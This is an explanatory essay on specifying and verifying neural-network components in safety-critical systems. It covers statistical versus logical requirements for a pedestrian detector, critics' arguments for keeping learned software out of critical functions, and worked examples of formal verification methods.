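# Specifying and verifying AI components by statistical or logical criteria

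## What logical and statistical specifications require

Engineers who write software for aircraft controls, railway signals or medical pumps normally start from a specification, a statement of what the program must do on every input it can receive. They then check the program against the specification by review, testing and sometimes mathematical proof. This process does not suit a learned component, whose behaviour is fitted to data instead of written as rules. Most learned components are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants are set by training on examples. There is usually no statement of the correct output for every input, and the makers know that the component will sometimes be wrong. Anyone who wants to use one in a critical system therefore has to decide what else to require of it and how to check that it meets those requirements.

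A logical specification must hold for every input in a stated set, so a component fails it with a single violation. A statistical specification allows failures as long as their rate stays below a stated limit over a stated distribution of inputs, and it requires evidence of this at a stated confidence level. A specification's tolerance is the failure rate or size of error it permits.

### One detector, three requirements

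A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians can combine two software components. The detector, a neural network, draws a box around each person in a camera's pictures, and the braking controller, written as ordinary code, stops the car if a box lies in its path. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use this pair to study requirements for machine learning. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe a fuller version they built, SMIRK, which adds a radar and runs only in a driving simulator. They also published its requirements, tests and safety argument. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has adopted a standard, FMVSS No. 127, that requires light vehicles to brake automatically for pedestrians. The rule dates from May 2024 and, as adopted, gave most manufacturers until September 1, 2029 to comply, according to *The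 Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

Write f for the detector, x for one picture, X for the set of pictures it may meet, and φ(x, f(x)) for the condition that the output is acceptable for that picture. The logical form of the requirement is then:

> for every x in X, φ(x, f(x)) holds.

SMIRK's top safety requirement has this shape, though it applies to the whole car: emergency braking must start if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian. A single failure to brake for a pedestrian violates it, and so does a single emergency stop for a traffic cone. Passing tests cannot show that the system meets the requirement unless the tests cover all of X. SMIRK's camera takes pictures of 752 by 480 pixels, and even at one byte of grey per pixel, the number of possible pictures has more than 860,000 digits. Most of those pictures are noise, but there are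 still far too many plausible road scenes to test. Showing that a system meets a logical specification over so large a set requires a proof.

The statistical form brings in a distribution of inputs, D, a tolerance, ε, and a permitted risk of being fooled by a lucky test, δ:

> for x drawn from D, φ(x, f(x)) holds with probability at least 1 − ε, shown at confidence 1 − δ.

Under their "if and only if" requirement, Borg and colleagues wrote requirements close to this form for the detector. They apply once the radar estimates that an object is less than four seconds from collision. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and may produce false positives at a rate of at most 0.1% per image within 80 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must not miss any pedestrian in more than one image. A single miss does not show that the detector fails any of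 these requirements. As worded, they set tolerances but no confidence level, so they do not specify how much testing is enough.

The confidence level is a property of the test procedure. If the true failure rate exceeds ε, the procedure must reject the component at least 1 − δ of the time. After Bennaceur and colleagues made a braking controller more cautious, their simulated car hit a child in 2 of 25 runs (8%). If those runs were independent, a car with a true collision rate of 20% would have two or fewer collisions in about one in ten batches of 25. The result therefore supports "below 20%" at roughly 90% confidence. It gives hardly any support to "below 10%", because a car with a true rate of exactly 10% would have two or fewer collisions more often than not. Tighter tolerances need more runs. Refuting a statistical claim requires more failures than chance could plausibly explain if the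 claim were true, and an intermediate count may neither establish nor refute the claim.

A different form suits programs that make random choices as they run. Write r for those choices:

> for every x in X, φ(x, f(x, r)) holds with probability at least 1 − ε over r.

Computer scientists have long accepted guarantees of this kind. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, for example, checks a number against randomly chosen witnesses. One round wrongly passes any given composite number with probability at most 1/4, so ten independent rounds all pass it with probability less than one in a million. The guarantee holds for every input, even one an adversary chose, and the user can strengthen it by running more rounds. To refute it, a critic would have to find an input on which the program fails more often than the guarantee allows, and run the program on that input many times to show this.

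If a pedestrian detector makes no random choices and misses a particular child in a particular picture, it will miss that child every time the car runs it on that picture. Its failure rate depends on the stream of pictures, so it changes when the stream changes. A 1% error rate therefore means something different for a trained detector than for a randomised algorithm, whose error rate comes from its own random choices.

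### What must exist before anyone can check

All three forms contain φ, and defining it takes several decisions. Borg and colleagues score the detector's box against the true one by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a correct detection and a lower score as a false positive. A miss is a pedestrian for whom the detector draws no box, so a box in the wrong place does not count towards the 7%. The definition can also be too strict. Two of their sample pictures score 0.3 and 0.4 and so count as errors, although braking would have been right in both. In one of them the true box was doubtful, because it had been stretched to include what was probably a single pixel of the pedestrian. Somebody therefore has to define an acceptable output for the detector and an acceptable action by the car as separate conditions.

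Someone or something must also judge each output against φ. A simulator can do this automatically because the program that draws the scene also supplies the pedestrian's position. On a real road, a person usually has to label the picture. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) uses one symbol for the classifier's answer and another for the answer of an oracle, such as a human, which counts as correct by definition. The miss rate is then the probability that the classifier answers "no pedestrian" given that the oracle answers "pedestrian". A requirement such as "fails with probability at most 5%" becomes a formula that is true or false of a data set. Testers can check the formula on a finite data set by going through every item. They can't do this for the true distribution from which the items came, so they use a finite sample in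 its place and a confidence level to allow for the difference between the two.

Finally, a specification needs a set or distribution of inputs. A component's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it may work. SMIRK's is deliberately small: single-lane asphalt roads in open country, clear daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed or stands still. The makers can choose the operating domain, but they have to measure the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of inputs the component receives in use.

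A logical specification needs only the domain, but a statistical one also needs the profile, because the same detector can pass under one profile and fail under another. Suppose a detector misses 2% of adults and 30% of children, and the specification tolerates missing 7% of pedestrians overall. Where one pedestrian in ten is a child, the detector misses 4.8% and passes. Outside a school, where half the pedestrians are children, it misses 16% and fails. Such a gap between adults and children is plausible. In simulations by Bennaceur and colleagues that kept the weather and clothing contrast fixed, a detector trained on a standard set of photographs found adults fairly steadily but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes.

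Those children were inside the operating domain, so their cases counted against the system. Bennaceur and colleagues separate valid failures like these from spurious ones, in which the scene breaks the assumptions behind the system's guarantees. They treat extreme fog as a sign that the domain needs a clearer limit, but they count failures in 50% fog as valid because cars do drive in it. The distinction is necessary but open to abuse, since a maker can redraw the domain after an embarrassing failure to exclude it.

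Choosing test cases to cover a domain differs from sampling them from a profile. For the whole SMIRK system, Borg and colleagues listed 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and angle, plus 324 combinations with objects such as cones and cubes. They cut these down to 38 scenarios in which every pair of parameter values still occurs together at least once. This is a way to look for counterexamples with few tests, but it is of little use for estimating failure rates, because how often a situation appears among the 38 scenarios is unrelated to how often it occurs on a road.

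### Random execution, training data and the missing definition

Arguments about AI in critical systems often run three properties together: the program makes random choices, its behaviour came from data, and nobody can write down what a correct output is. They are independent of each other. The prime-number test makes random choices, but people wrote it by hand and its definition of correctness is exact. A pedestrian detector that engineers wrote by hand, as they did before neural networks took over, with rules about edges and outlines, is neither random nor learned, and still nobody could state in terms of pixels when its answer is right. A trained network whose constants no longer change can be fully deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output whenever the input and internal state are the same, and yet have no specification. (Language models, which usually pick each next word partly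 by chance, add random execution to the other two properties.)

The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a neural network as a precise mathematical function. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. One example network, with three units in its middle layer, computes exactly the larger of two numbers. Another has the same structure but less tidy constants, and what it computes is less clear. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These outputs look like approximations of the larger number, so one could require the output to be within 0.1 of the larger number for every pair of numbers between 0 and 100. This is a logical specification with an error tolerance but no probability. The network violates it at (4, 93), where the output is 0.21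 too low.

Requirements for pictures are harder to specify because there is no definition comparable to "the larger number". Bollig points out that it is extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Kawamoto acknowledges the same limit in a logical notation for classifier requirements, because whether an image shows a panda has no mathematical definition and the answer has to come from outside the formula.

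Some other properties of an image classifier can be defined. The standard one is robustness, which requires that a small enough change to a picture not change the answer. Robustness is precise and can be proved, but it does not make a classifier correct. A detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is perfectly robust, yet it misses every pedestrian.

*Perception contracts* can recover more of the lost specification. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a contract as a map from the true state of the system to the set of outputs that the perception module may return in that state. For the braking car, a contract might allow any estimate between 28 and 32 metres when the pedestrian is really 30 metres away. Because the contract is defined on the true state, nobody has to specify which pixels make a pedestrian. Someone still has to show that the network's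 outputs stay inside the permitted set, over at least the part of the environment the contract covers.

### Why deterministic software admits statistics

Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, reject the argument that software is deterministic, therefore not stochastic (involving chance), and therefore cannot be treated statistically. Some engineers hold this view, which would make it odd to speak of the probability of failure of a frozen detector that does the same thing every time. The paper calls a program nominally deterministic if its initial memory state and the inputs received so far fix the state of memory at every later point. For example, adding one to x changes its value from A to A + 1 and leaves every other variable unchanged. The paper accepts that much software meets this definition but denies that this makes it predictable.

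The first example is the pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces numbers that look random. It can be tested because it always returns the same number for the same input. But if the generator is a good one, no available computing power is enough to work out that number without running the generator.

The second example is a short loop. It starts with x = 0.534, replaces x by λ(1 − x²) − 1 a very large number of times, and then sets y to 1 if x is below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. Each step uses only basic arithmetic, but for suitable values of λ the sequence is chaotic, so two sequences that differ by an arbitrarily small amount at one step eventually become unrelated. At λ = 2, a small difference roughly doubles at each step on average, so the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic, about one part in 10¹⁶, overwhelms the result after about fifty steps. The computer will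 return the same y on every run with the same arithmetic, but nobody can say in advance which value that will be, and it need not be the mathematically correct one.

Both examples show that a deterministic process can be unpredictable, but neither is much like a pedestrian detector. The smaller detector that Bennaceur and colleagues used processes a picture in under six milliseconds, and anyone who has the picture can find out the detector's output by running it. But nobody can foresee which picture will arrive. Another argument from Ladkin and colleagues, about inputs, applies better here. Suppose a program finishes on every input in some set, and each input is marked 1 if the program succeeds on it and 0 if it fails. The marks are not random, but if the inputs arrive with certain frequencies, the proportion of zeros among them is a well-defined number that can be estimated from a sample.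 Ladkin and colleagues compare this with throwing a die. Newton's laws and the equations of fluid flow determine how the die will land, and a bystander who filmed the release could in principle compute the result, but bystanders who know only the rough range of the throw are right to bet by the odds.

This justifies statistical reasoning about deterministic software, but a particular estimate can still be unsound. The failure rate depends on both the program and its operational profile, so an estimate from the wrong profile may be worthless. Failures may also not be independent. Five consecutive pictures from one camera are nearly identical, so a deterministic detector that misses a pedestrian in the first is likely to miss the same pedestrian in the rest. If the detector misses 7% of pedestrians in single pictures, treating the misses as independent gives a probability of less than two in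 a million for five misses in a row, which is probably far too low. The SMIRK requirement on runs of five pictures addresses this problem directly.

Ladkin and colleagues add that real systems are rarely deterministic. A deterministic system would need hardware without intermittent faults, and it could not keep data from earlier use, depend on a clock, or have race conditions, which are errors that depend on which of two processes finishes first. They cite the Therac-25 radiation machines, in which such an error killed patients. Users vary as well. The British Post Office apparently assumed for years that anyone who got a wrong result from its Horizon computer system was at fault, and this assumption contributed to a miscarriage of justice.

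### Verification, validation and the assurance case

Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that a system meeting its specification will also do what people need where they use it. Bennaceur and colleagues rely on an old formula from requirements engineering, in which the specification and assumptions about the environment must together guarantee the requirement. If one assumption is that pedestrians are visible, a detector can meet its specification in fog and the car can still hit someone. Verification would not find this fault, because it lies in the assumption.

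The automotive standard ISO 21448, as Borg and colleagues describe it, divides the work similarly. Verification covers the hazardous scenarios that engineers already know. Validation searches for hazardous scenarios they don't know, then estimates how likely a car is to encounter one. For a learned component, validation is a much larger task than verification because its makers never listed the cases it handles.

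An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. SMIRK's follows a University of York method that requires 34 separate items of evidence, including results from tests that engineers outside the development work led, using pictures held back from development. Borg and colleagues remark that even their tiny operating domain produced a large safety case. Such a case must connect the two layers of requirements. A detector can stay within its 7% tolerance and still miss one particular pedestrian in every picture, leading to a collision, so meeting the tolerances does not guarantee "brake if and only if". In the case, developers must also explain why the remaining gap is acceptable. One consideration in SMIRK's hazard analysis is that a driver can still brake when the detector misses someone, but can do nothing about an emergency stop for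 no reason. That is a judgement about people and roads, which testing the detector cannot provide. Borg and colleagues make no claim beyond the simulator and warn that SMIRK must never go into a real vehicle.

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what to do with the detector. Some would keep it out of any function on which lives depend, arguing that engineers cannot verify it against a specification nobody can write. Others would specify the properties that can be written down, such as robustness, and prove that they hold for every input in a set. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, warns that such proofs scale badly and depend on assumptions about the environment. A third group would leave the network unproved and enclose it in conventional software, including run-time monitors that check its outputs and can override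 them. The last group would set a tolerance and test the detector on inputs that represent its use, accepting that, as *Science of Safe AI* also notes, a probabilistic guarantee can miss rare events and may not hold if the inputs change.

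## The case for keeping learned software out of critical functions

The argument against using learned components is older than today's neural networks. In the 1980s, many artificial intelligence (AI) projects built expert systems, programs that imitated specialists by following rules of thumb. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, argued in *Why Engineers Should Not Use Artificial Intelligence* (1988) that many such methods were "cut and try" methods that would not lead to trustworthy products. He concluded that conventional analysis and sound engineering could solve many of the same problems.

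### What Parnas demands of a program

Parnas extended the objection to machine learning in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a column for *Communications of the ACM*. He objects to programs built on heuristics, which are rules that come from experience and have no theory behind them. People can use heuristics safely, he argues, because most of them won't follow a rule when it would lead them to do something stupid. A computer follows its instructions regardless, so in his view its developers must be able to show that its program will "behave correctly in any situation that might arise". He counts machine-learning algorithms as heuristic because they may fail in unusual situations.

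This amounts to requiring developers to write a logical specification and show that the program meets it. SMIRK's pedestrian detector could not qualify, because its requirements allow it to miss some pedestrians.

Parnas also wants developers to document the conditions under which a program works, and he illustrates the need with a dispute over a doctoral thesis about an AI program that generated parsers, the parts of a compiler that divide a program into its constituents. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, thought the thesis was good because it solved a practical problem. Robert Floyd, a pioneer of parsing, thought it was bad because nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle, and he could prove that known mathematical methods handled more. Parnas also once examined a program that answered typed questions about drawings, such as whether a triangle lay inside a rectangle.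 It worked when its author demonstrated it but failed repeatedly when Parnas chose the inputs. The thesis supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users".

Parnas does not forbid heuristics altogether. He considers them safe under either of two conditions:

- The specification allows several acceptable solutions, and the heuristic only selects one of them or decides the order in which to present them.
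- The heuristic speeds up a search that will either find a solution or establish that there is none.

A route planner could meet the first condition by using a learned component to rank routes that ordinary code has already checked for closed roads. A railway timetabling program could meet the second by letting a neural network guess which arrangement of trains to try next. A bad guess wastes time, but the program still checks each arrangement for conflicts and will try all of them if necessary. The rule behind both conditions, given in Parnas's talk slides *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), is that the program's results must not depend on the heuristic's choices being correct. Parnas therefore has no objection to a neural network whose mistakes cannot make the output wrong. A pedestrian detector meets neither condition, because only one answer is correct and the detector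 does not keep searching until it has confirmed that answer.

The second condition needs a qualification in control systems, where a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. If a run of bad guesses can delay a braking command until braking no longer helps, the heuristic affects correctness. The makers would then also have to limit how long the search can run.

Parnas considers even AI programs that almost always work "dangerous because we learn to depend on them". A failure may go unnoticed, and users who do notice it may be unprepared to carry on without the program. He regards AI as harmless where people can accept a wrong answer or no answer, as with a phone assistant.

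Parnas advises engineers who cannot find a sound method to change the problem. A factory had employed assistants to fetch tools from a box into which assembly workers threw them, and a research laboratory tried to replace the assistants with robots. The best computer vision of the time could not pick out the right tool from the heap. Eventually the workers handed each tool to the robot, which put it in the box itself and remembered where it was. "It is wiser to modify the problem than to accept a heuristic solution," Parnas concludes. Some driverless metro lines apply the same principle by putting walls and sliding doors along the platform edge, so that the train has less need to recognise people on the track. The method works where somebody controls the surroundings, as in a factory or a metro, but nobody can wall off every street that a car might use.

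### Boiten on composition and testing

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, makes a more technical argument in *Does current AI represent a dead end*, an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing. He spent his first twenty years of research on formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to make systems follow precise specifications. These methods depend on compositionality, which means engineers can understand a system from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together.

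Suppose one module turns a radar echo into a distance, another turns the distance into a braking command, and each has a thousand cases to check. If both modules have exact specifications, engineers can check them separately, for a total of 2,000 cases. Without such specifications, they might have to check the modules together, in up to a million combinations. Separate checking also lets different teams work at the same time, and anyone who reuses a module can rely on the earlier results.

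Boiten argues that a large neural network has no parts of this kind. Each artificial neuron follows a precise formula, but neither the formulas nor the connections explain much about what the whole network does. Engineers therefore have to test the network as a whole, and it has far too many possible inputs to try them all. They also lack a good measure of how thorough their tests are. With ordinary code, testers can at least record which instructions the tests have executed, but every calculation in a network involves the entire system. Retraining a network to remove one error can also introduce others that are hard to find. Boiten concludes that professional responsibility rules out current AI systems in "any serious application", and he calls AI safety intellectually dishonest when all its techniques are based on testing.

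Boiten's point about repairs is his most persuasive. Engineers can rerun their old tests on a retrained detector, although he says such regression testing is not possible. But if the detector passes, they learn little about the inputs they did not test. In well-structured code, by contrast, they could trace which functions depend on the one they changed and would not need to retest the others.

The argument is weaker on random behaviour. Boiten objects that one correct answer from a stochastic system shows only that it can answer correctly, not that it will do so often enough. That is true, but repeated runs can measure how often it answers correctly. He also assumes, in dismissing testing, that evidence must cover every input, which a statistical specification does not require. The software-engineering researcher Mary Shaw argues for statistical foundations instead.

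Boiten still accepts current AI systems as limited components of larger systems that can reliably detect and manage the AI's errors. He also accepts them in fields such as weather prediction, where people have always expected probabilities.

### Failures on ordinary inputs

An exchange in *Communications of the ACM* in 2018 and 2019 concerned which inputs make networks fail. In *Learning Machine Learning*, Lewis and Denning (2018) wrote that a network is quite reliable on inputs from its training set, but that critical systems will meet new and often unanticipated situations. They asked how anyone can know that the network's response will not cause a disaster, and wrote, "The answer is we cannot." In their view, people can only experiment with untrained inputs and build trust slowly.

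Parnas replied in the letters pages that machine learning is often a lazy programmer's way to solve a problem. He wrote that it may produce a passable algorithm when a person who studied the problem would have found a much better one, and that the trained network may fail unexpectedly on data radically different from its training set. Lewis and Denning largely agreed, but added that nobody could ignore AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself for several days, and that people value quick solutions even when they cannot understand them.

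Two researchers in Wollongong, Australia, then wrote in to report failures on data almost identical to the training set. They had tested the obstacle detector in Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The detector uses data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The researchers took frames from Apollo's training data, each normally containing more than 100,000 measured points, and added ten points at random places outside the driving area. In 27 of 1,000 tests, the software failed to detect an obstacle on the road. A single added point was enough in 24 of those tests, and two were enough in the other three. The researchers noted that a tiny particle in the air, or ordinary sensor noise, could produce such a point.

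The tests used 10,000 random points in all, so at least one point in about 400 could hide an obstacle by itself. A miss in one frame need not lead to a collision, because the software may detect the obstacle in the next frame, and the tests covered only one product as it was in 2019 or earlier. Even so, the result is evidence that makers cannot meet Parnas's demand for a documented domain simply by declaring a network safe for all inputs that closely resemble its training data.

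Lewis and Denning agreed completely with the letter. Parnas wrote that such dangers exist whenever developers do not know a program's precise behaviour, whether or not it is a neural network. He had heard researchers say with apparent pride that their devices sometimes surprised them, and he thought a good engineer would be ashamed of this. He also admitted that developers of conventional systems rarely know exactly what their products will do.

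### What the proposed bans would cover

Parnas and Boiten object to AI only where errors matter, so neither calls for a total ban on learned components. A ban by function excludes these components only from named tasks, such as aiming a weapon. A different kind of rule restricts the type of model, allowing only frozen models, which no longer learn, or deterministic ones.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) that government agencies and non-governmental organisations should prohibit using generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon, on the spot or remotely. Generative AI covers models that produce text, images or sound, including the large language models behind chatbots. She considers it unready even as an assistive tool in a weapon system. She applies the same reasoning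 to every safety-critical system, which she defines as any system that can directly or indirectly cause injury or death.

Cummings would lift the ban once developers can reliably predict hallucinations, which are answers that a model has wholly or partly made up, and have access to real-world test facilities. Under the first condition, a model with very rare but unexplained errors would stay banned, while one with more frequent errors in known circumstances might become acceptable if its makers could compensate for them. Her example is a car that tends to hallucinate in tunnels because of shadows, a problem that brighter headlights might prevent.

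She cites hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing, 58% in legal analysis, and between 33% and 79% for later OpenAI models. None of these rates comes from weapon control, and all the models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail in a weapon. Her evidence from self-driving cars is closer to weapon control. Missed objects account for about 10% of the crashes in US federal data, and cars braking for objects that do not exist have caused about twice as many. In March 2023 a car run by the company Cruise drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software had in effect filtered out the rear section.

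These failures came from older kinds of machine learning, mainly computer vision, which Cummings's ban would still allow. It would also allow a detector like SMIRK's. She says such methods reliably perform basic skills and rule-based tasks on drones, but she doubts that any AI should control weapons while self-driving cars still need remote human supervisors. She does not think human supervision solves the problem, because people handling many false reports under time pressure tend to follow the machine's recommendation without question.

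Cummings concedes that a ban makes the conditions it sets harder to meet. Developers learned how common false braking was only by collecting data from real roads, and she thinks simulation alone probably cannot bring generative AI to maturity. Military drones had 30 years of research and development before their first deployment, whereas generative AI had no military development. She recommends building physical test ranges where systems can face realistic conditions without endangering the public, and repeats this in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026).

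For nuclear weapons, Alice Saltini proposes a ban that covers fewer functions but more kinds of model. Writing for the European Leadership Network, she asks for a moratorium on neural networks in critical systems for nuclear command, control and communications until the technology is fully explainable. She imagines a deep-learning system raising a false alarm, perhaps because a routine submarine drill coincided with peculiar atmospheric conditions, and nobody being able to establish the cause. Existing commitments call for human control over nuclear decisions but don't restrict the choice of software, so a neural network could still supply the warning on which a president acts. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a US defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI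 should never have the authority to initiate a launch.

In a related complaint for the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf argues that disputes about human oversight and companies' "red lines" distract from the inaccuracy of generative models. Some developers prefer a technical barrier. In CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a company representative explains that a company can keep its models out of weapons hardware by offering access only through the cloud, because autonomous systems must run their models locally. This barrier would not satisfy Cummings, whose ban also covers models that direct a weapon remotely.

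In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (2026), written for the New Lines Institute, a think tank, Vincent Carchidi sets two minimum conditions for safety-critical use: outputs must be accurate for the intended application, and the same input must always produce the same output. These conditions come close to a rule that admits only deterministic models, but Carchidi does not propose a prohibition. He asks the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. The standard IEC 61508 already advises against some uses of AI in safety functions.

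### Tasks without a written rule

One of Parnas's own stories exposes a difficulty for his position. Early AI researchers tried to write programs that recognised printed characters by asking people how they told an "8" from a "B", but the rules people gave consistently failed when programmers tried them. People could do the job but could not explain how. Parnas's solution was again to avoid the problem, since text written on a computer is already machine-readable.

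In 2017 Parnas could still describe character recognition as unsolved, citing websites that keep programs out by asking visitors to type distorted letters. Networks trained on examples now read such letters well, although nobody has written down the rules that early researchers failed to find. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how deep learning changed object recognition and scene understanding by letting algorithms learn automatically. For many such tasks, engineers have no hand-written program that works as well. Parnas is right that conventional hardware and software could reproduce any network's behaviour, but the copy would contain the same mass of constants and be no easier to understand.

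All this shows that keeping learned software out of critical functions means giving up some benefits. It does not show that the loss is too great, because a task's usefulness is not evidence that a particular program performs it safely.

### When refusal costs lives

Keeping learned software out of critical functions can lead to deaths that a learned component would have prevented. When the US road-safety regulator adopted its automatic-braking rule, it estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. The estimate covers braking for both vehicles and pedestrians. The rule does not require neural networks, but carmakers commonly use them to recognise people.

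Parnas's warning about dependence suggests that drivers with automatic braking might pay less attention and cancel out its benefit. Suppose drivers alone would hit 100 pedestrians over some period, and automatic braking would prevent 60 of those collisions. The number of dangerous situations would have to rise from 100 to 250 before the 40% that the system fails to prevent again produced 100 collisions. If the system prevented 99% of collisions, dangerous situations would have to become 100 times as common. On this calculation, a more reliable system leaves more room for inattention, which counts against the idea that programs that almost always work are especially dangerous.

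The calculation leaves out unnecessary emergency stops, which are themselves a hazard. It also assumes that the system works equally well in the additional dangerous situations. If those situations arise mostly in dark, wet conditions, where the detector performs badly, the benefit disappears sooner. Parnas's warning applies more strongly where people have lost the skill to act without the program, or where every copy fails at once and nobody has a substitute ready.

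Developers lose much less by refusing to use learned software where a conventional method works as well. Parnas suggests that researchers ask whether a computer can safely control the speed of a car following another. Engineers can approach that task using measured distances and the laws of motion, without defining what a car looks like.

### Repeatable errors

Cummings bases part of her case on the claim that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, even on the same input. This is not true of neural networks in general. As Lewis and Denning point out, a trained network has a fixed function until someone updates its training. Language models do usually vary their answers, but an operator can largely remove the variation by always taking the most probable word. The model could still make errors, such as inventing the same legal case each time it is given the same question.

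Repeatability is useful because investigators can replay a failure, and a single test shows what the component does with that exact input. Freezing a model also ensures that the version in use is the one the engineers tested. None of this makes the output correct, so Carchidi is right to require accuracy as well as consistency.

A rule that demanded determinism alone would also exclude some good programs, such as the randomised test for prime numbers.

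### Conventional software also fails

On July 19, 2024, the US company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers of its Falcon security program. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike later explained that the new file made the program look for a 21st input value when the program had supplied only 20, so it tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 values. No learned component caused the failure. The code was deterministic, but this did not protect the machines that received the file, which failed in the same way.

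Parnas had explained in 1985 why such errors persist. That year he resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for a planned missile-defence system, because he believed that nobody could make its software trustworthy. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contrasts software with traditional engineering products, in which small changes in input cause correspondingly small changes in output. Software has an enormous number of possible states and no such regularity, so even the most competent programmers cannot avoid serious errors. Parnas wrote that mathematical logic was still far from able to handle even small software systems, and that programs became reliable only through changes made in the field. Proof methods have since improved, but most conventional software still falls short of the standard he set in 2017.

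Conventional software also fails seriously, so the stronger argument for banning learned components is that engineers can find and fix the faults in conventional software. CrowdStrike's engineers could trace the crash to one missing value, correct the mismatch and explain why the correction worked. When a network fails to detect a child, its developers cannot trace the error to a comparable line of code, and retraining may remove that error but introduce another. This is a good reason to choose conventional software wherever it can do the job. Where only a network can do it, Parnas's standard allows the network only if someone proves that it behaves correctly on every input it may receive.

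## The case for proving logical properties of learned components

Researchers in neural-network verification try to supply the kind of proof that Parnas demands. A trained network is a mathematical function with fixed constants, so people can prove theorems about it as they can about any other function, without knowing why the constants have those values. Bollig compares a network to a program in this respect, because both follow a precise sequence of instructions.

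A typical requirement has a precondition, which describes a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs for them. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that every input in the set leads to an acceptable output. If the requirement is false, the verifier should find a counterexample, which is an input in the set with an unacceptable output.

### A proof by hand

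A network with one input and two units is enough to show how this works. Each unit applies ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged:

> f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose that x can be any number from 0 to 2 and that f(x) must never exceed 1.5. Testing a million values of x would leave infinitely many untested, so a verifier works with whole ranges. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time:

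- ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2.
- x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
- The difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

The resulting range, [−1, 2], is inconclusive because it includes values above 1.5 that f may never reach. The upper bound of 2 combines the first unit's output at x = 2 with the second unit's output at some x no greater than 1. This happens because interval arithmetic discards the information that both units receive the same x.

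The proof succeeds if we split the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, and keep the expression in x for each part:

- From 0 to 1, ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(x − 1) = 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1.
- From 1 to 2, ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(x − 1) = x − 1, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The output therefore never exceeds 1, so the requirement holds for every x in the range. If the limit had been 0.9, the second part would have refuted the requirement, because every x from 1 to 2 gives an output of 1.

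Splitting at x = 1 would not have been enough with plain intervals, which give a range of 0 to 2 for the second part. A further split at 1.5 would have completed the proof, with an upper bound of exactly 1.5 on each half. Cruder bounds can thus prove the same property with more pieces, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each input once gives 2 pieces for one input, 32 for five inputs and more than a million for twenty.

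### Constraint solving and branch and bound

A constraint solver approaches the same problem by searching for a counterexample, an x that satisfies both 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and f(x) > 1.5. Each ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. Once the solver has fixed the state of every unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard methods can solve them. Where the second unit is off, x is at most 1, so f(x) = x cannot exceed 1.5. Where both units are on, f(x) = 1. No combination of states allows a counterexample, which proves the requirement.

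The units in a network with 300 ReLUs can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Many of these combinations are impossible for the inputs in question, and a good solver rules out large groups of them at once.

Most of today's leading verifiers use branch and bound, which automates the steps of the hand proof. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes the basic procedure. The verifier computes bounds on the output for a set of inputs. If the bounds show that the requirement holds throughout the set, the verifier discards the set. If they show that the requirement fails throughout, it reports a violation. Otherwise, it splits the set and repeats the procedure on each part. Some verifiers split the range of an input, while others split on whether a ReLU unit is on or off.

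A verifier is sound if all its proofs and counterexamples are valid, and complete if it always reaches an answer in finite time. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete, as the undecided range in the example shows. Completeness may be of little practical use, however, because a complete verifier can still take longer than anyone will wait.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

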